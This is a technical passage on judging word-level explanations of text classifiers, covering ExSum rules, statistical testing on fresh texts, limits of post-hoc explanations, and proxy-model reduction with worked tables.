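One example is a sentence from a film review that calls a plot shaky but the script "memorable" for its "great one-liners". A RoBERTa model correctly classified it as positive. SHAP gave 0.48 to "memorable", 0.37 to "great" and −0.02 to "for", on a scale where the largest absolute score in the test set is 1. These scores alone don't show that the model generally gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words and ignores function words.

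Zhou and colleagues wrote the first half of this conclusion as a rule that words at least as positive as "memorable", by the dataset's own ratings, score 0.48 or more. The rule was right for 3.1% of the words it covered. They had to lower the minimum score to −0.01 to make it right for 90.4% of them. The second half was right more often, but still only 64% of function words scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

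ExSum has three measures. Let $u$ be a word occurrence drawn by picking a random text and then a random word in it. Let $e(u)$ be its score, and let $b$ be the range that the rule predicts. Let $v$ be another random occurrence, which the rule need not cover.

$$\text{coverage}=P(\text{the rule applies to }u)$$

$$\text{validity}=P\bigl(e(u)\in b\mid \text{the rule applies to }u\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-P\bigl(e(v)\in b\bigr)$$

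Coverage is the share of all word occurrences that the rule is about, and validity is how often it is right about them. Sharpness is high if few scores in the whole collection fall in the range. (The exact definition ignores scores equal to the word's own, so that a rule predicting exactly zero loses nothing because zeros are common.)

Widening a range can only add scores to it, so validity never falls and sharpness never rises. For words like "memorable", a range from 0.48 to 1 has a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of 3.1%. A range from −0.01 to 1 has a validity of 90.4% but a sharpness of 28.6%, meaning 71.4% of all scores fall in it. The wider rule is usually right about these words mainly because it would usually be right about any word.

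The word with scores of 0.8 and −0.4 can be tested in the same way. Suppose its ten occurrences come from a collection of 500 ten-word texts, so a rule about the word has a coverage of 0.2%. The values in the table's third column are invented.

| Predicted range | Validity | Share of all scores in the range | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 to 0.42 (near the mean) | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60% | 1% | 99% |
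| Above 0 ("pushes predictions up") | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| −0.5 to 1 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

The range around the signed mean is wrong for every use of the word. The claim that the word pushes predictions up is right in 60% of its uses, but 55% of all the words in this collection have positive scores, so the claim hardly distinguishes this word from others.

An ExSum rule can also refer to the rest of the text. If all four negative scores occur after "not", one rule can predict scores of −0.5 to −0.3 after "not" and another can predict 0.7 to 0.9 for the other uses. Both rules have a validity of 100%, and both are sharp if few other words score in those ranges. A lexicon with one entry per word cannot include separate scores for the two cases.

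### How far a few explanations go

To test how well people's usual ways of generalising work, Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who look at the explanations of 1, 10 or 30 review sentences. One kind of reader starts with a belief, for instance that function words score between −0.05 and 0.05, and adjusts it to fit the explanations. Another has no prior belief and uses the range containing the middle 90% of the observed scores. A third treats each word separately and predicts the range of scores seen for that word, plus a margin of 0.03 on each side.

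The table shows the validity of the resulting rules on 1,910 other sentences, averaged over five random choices of explanations.

| Reader's method | Words | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Positive words | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Prior belief | Function words | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Observed range | Positive words | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Observed range | Function words | 73% | 84% | 86% |
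| One range per word | All words seen | 41% | 68% | 78% |

Readers who held a belief hardly improved as they saw more explanations, because the belief was wrong. Those who relied on the observed range improved, but largely because their ranges grew wider, with sharpness for positive words falling from 56% to 26%. Choosing a varied set of sentences with LIME's selection procedure generally gave lower validity than choosing sentences at random, because a varied set has too few common words.

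### Nine rules for film reviews

The researchers then wrote their own rules for the RoBERTa model, using 300 sentences to develop and adjust them. They aimed for 90% validity and kept the other 1,910 sentences for the final test.

| Words covered | Range of SHAP scores | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
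| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.10 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Function words and punctuation | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
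| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |

The rule for strongly negative adjectives is the most useful, because about 92% of them score below −0.06, compared with 16.5% of all words. Strongly positive words differ much less from the rest, since 92% of them score above 0.01 but so do 60% of all words. The rule for weakly positive words is nearly uninformative, because 89% of all scores fall in its range.

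On the 1,910 test sentences, the nine rules together had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. The same ranges would be right for random words about 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a crude understanding that misses many subtleties.

Such rules can miss how a word is used in a particular sentence. In one example from the data, "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a score of −0.82, one of the more extreme in the collection, although its sentiment rating is close to neutral. The rule for weakly positive words allows no score below −0.11. The average score for "same" would presumably be small, which would hide this use.

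Function words make up nearly half of the words, and lexicon builders often delete them. Here their scores lean positive. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to rate ungrammatical sentences as more negative. Masking a function word makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the word gets a positive score for keeping the sentence intact.

### Question pairs and a direct test of word averages

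For a second task, Zhou and colleagues used LIME to explain a BERT model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing, so the word scores for this task are not Shapley values. They wrote eleven rules from 500 question pairs and tested them on about 40,000 others.

Some of these rules could not be entries in a lexicon. One such rule applies when a noun, verb, adjective or pronoun occurs once in each question. The model should treat both occurrences alike, so the rule predicts that their scores will be within a certain distance of each other, whatever the scores are. A distance of 0.07 was enough for a validity of 90.9% on pairs that the model judged to be different, but the distance had to be 0.18 for pairs that it judged to have the same meaning.

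When the model judged two questions to be different, words that occur in only one of them scored between −0.35 and 0.01 in 90% of cases, so they mostly counted against a match. When the model judged the questions to be the same, no range with 90% validity reached 10% sharpness, and the researchers stopped looking for a rule. They suggest that the model may answer "different" by default, whereas "same" depends on every part of both questions fitting together. An average over all pairs would combine the predictable scores with the unpredictable ones.

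The researchers also tested word averages directly. For every word in the 500 pairs, they predicted a range around its average score and set the range's width to match the sharpness of their own rules.

| | Word averages | Eleven written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | More than 2,000 | 11 |
| Validity on the original 500 pairs | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Validity on new pairs | 84.4% | 90.0% |
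| Coverage on new pairs | 82.3% | 100% |
| Sharpness on new pairs | 29.4% | 29.1% |

Word averages contain information, since the same ranges would fit a random word only about 71% of the time. But their validity drops by more than six points on new pairs, and nearly a fifth of the words in those pairs have no entry. The drop comes from fitting a separate range to each of 2,000 words, many of them rare, so averaged Shapley values should also lose validity, though perhaps by a different amount.

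Writing each set of rules took the researchers about three hours, and the results depend on which properties of a word they thought to include. *CFIRE* (2026) presents an automatic alternative for tabular data. It looks for combinations of features that are often important together in local explanations and builds decision rules from them. Unlike ExSum's rules, which describe the scores, these describe the model's decisions.

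### Why a rule needs fresh texts

A range that covers every score a word has received so far must fit those scores, so its validity on the original texts is no evidence that it holds for other texts. In the film reviews, the separate ranges for each word were 100% valid on the 30 sentences used to build them and 78% valid on other sentences.

The expected loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a word has scores from $n$ texts, and a further text comes from the same source. The new score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. It falls outside the old range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so

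$$P(\text{outside the range})=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

This figure is 50% with three texts and 18% with ten, and it takes 19 texts to reach 10%. Many entries in the lexicons described so far are based on fewer than 19.

Some of the words that look most dependable may do so only by chance. If 1,000 words occur in five texts each, and each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, about 63 words will have the same sign in all five texts. In new texts, those words will keep that sign only half of the time.

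The test also needs enough texts. For the word that scored above zero in six texts out of ten, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 31% to 83%. Even if a word scores above zero in all ten fresh texts, the rule could still fail in up to a quarter of the word's uses. If a researcher changes a rule after seeing where it fails, the new version needs testing on another fresh set, because it was based partly on the results from the first.

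### What local scores can prove about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined how much a local explanation reveals about a model. They assume the reader knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees. Learning the model's output for one input $x_0$ rules out every function in the class with a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more.

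They call the explanation informative if the functions that remain are less flexible as a group than they were before the reader saw it. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity,

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr],$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is a random label of 1 or −1. If the class $\mathcal F$ contains a function that fits almost any set of random labels, the complexity is high, and knowing that a model belongs to the class reveals little about its outputs.

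Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. In the version of SHAP they study, background data fill in the missing features. The scores for $x_0$ then depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, random new inputs practically never share a value with $x_0$, so a deep tree can put each one in its own tiny leaf and give it any output without changing the scores for $x_0$.

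For trees of limited depth, SHAP is provably informative once $n$ is large enough. The scores sum to the output for $x_0$ minus the average output, so we can calculate that average from the scores and the output for $x_0$. Trees with few leaves cannot fit every set of labels while also having the right average, so knowing this average rules out some of these trees.

The proofs assume continuous features, so they don't apply directly to texts, which often share words, but a similar argument does. Shapley values computed with mask tokens depend only on the model's outputs for the explained text and its masked versions. A reader who knows nothing else about the model therefore can't rule out any output for a different review. But a reader who knows that a classifier gives each word a fixed weight can read that weight off a single explanation and apply it to any other text.

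Günther and colleagues add that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, so if each one is uninformative, the whole set is too. An average contains no more information than the scores it comes from, so a lexicon of averaged Shapley values cannot guarantee anything about how a complex model behaves on a text outside the explanation set, however many texts that set contains.

A guarantee is a strict standard, though. High accuracy on 1,000 test texts would also fail it, because a sufficiently deep tree could be right about those texts and wrong about all others. Accuracy is still good evidence if the texts are a random sample, since a model that is usually wrong would almost never get a random thousand right. The same reasoning supports a rule that holds for 90% of a word's occurrences in fresh texts. Günther and colleagues expect that more explanations should allow claims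 about, for example, whether a model relies on spurious features, but they leave the theory to future work. Their definition also counts any reduction in complexity as informative, so an informative explanation may still reveal very little.

### Several local models instead of one average

If a single average fits badly, a small set of explanations may fit better. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with several hundred local explanations, each a simple model that predicts the complex model's output from the features. It tries every simple model on every case and keeps a few, called proxies, that together fit most cases well.

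Let $g_i$ be one of the simple models, $\hat y_j$ the complex model's output for case $j$, and $\ell$ a measure of error. One version of the method looks for a set $S$ of $k$ proxies that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\hat y_j\bigr),$$

which is the average error when each case uses its best proxy. Another maximises the share of cases for which at least one proxy has an acceptably small error, and a third balances the two aims. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one proxy at a time, always the one that helps most. This is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

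Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve tabular datasets, with explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP and other methods. They measured fidelity, which they define as the average error between a proxy's output and the complex model's, so lower is better. In the results they highlight, five proxies matched or beat the full set of 500 local explanations on test data, and adding more proxies made little difference.

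The table gives figures for five proxies chosen from 100 LIME explanations. A case counts as covered if at least one proxy fits it well enough. Errors can't be compared between rows because the datasets have different scales and the particle jet dataset uses a different error measure.

| Dataset | Training cases covered | Test error, balanced method | Test error, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
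| Air quality | 80% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gas turbine emissions | 86% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Particle jets | 86% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Small molecules | 78% | 1.14 | 1.18 |

A single model can predict better than a set of proxies. On census data about adults, a single linear model had a lower test error than even the full set of local explanations, although it fitted only about 60% of the cases well. One likely reason is that a new case has no explanation of its own, so the researchers give it the proxy of the most similar training case, which may be the wrong one.

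For the word with scores of 0.8 and −0.4, predicting the mean of 0.32 every time gives an average squared error of 0.35. Choosing between the two scores gives no error when the choice is right and a squared error of 1.44 when it is wrong. It is therefore more accurate than using the mean only if the choice is wrong in fewer than 24% of texts.

This choice would probably be harder for text than for tables. Every row of a table has the same columns, but two reviews may share little except function words, so a local model from one review has no scores for most words in another. The separate word lists for questions, requests and other dialogue acts avoid both problems because they use groups known in advance and average over many texts in each group. These lists worked better than a single list for machine-written dialogues.

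### When the rule holds but the scores are wrong

ExSum checks whether a claim fits the scores, not whether the scores describe the model accurately. If an explanation method gave every word a score of zero, the single rule "every word scores zero" would have 100% coverage, validity and sharpness but reveal nothing about the model. Zhou and colleagues mention such explanations as an extreme case, trivially easy to understand and completely wrong.

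Less extreme errors can affect the paper's own rules. The film review scores come from Partition SHAP, so some function words may owe their scores to the words beside them. A rule about function words would then fit the scores but misdescribe the model. Testing the rule on new texts would not reveal the mistake, because Partition SHAP would repeat it. A deletion test could help, as could replacing the word in real sentences and recording how the model's output changes.

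People outside the company that runs a model often cannot make such checks freely. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor or a group of users who can only request decisions and their explanations, and who pool the responses to look for inconsistencies. The paper proves bounds on how many requests this takes.

Even accurate scores describe only the model. Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together justify a claim about the phenomenon the model was trained on. Researchers can use them to form hypotheses, but those need support from other evidence. For instance, the rules for film reviews suggest that negative adjectives indicate a reviewer's opinion more reliably than positive words do. Testing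 that would require reviews from other sources and readers' judgements of them, because the pattern could also come from how RoBERTa learned from this one collection.
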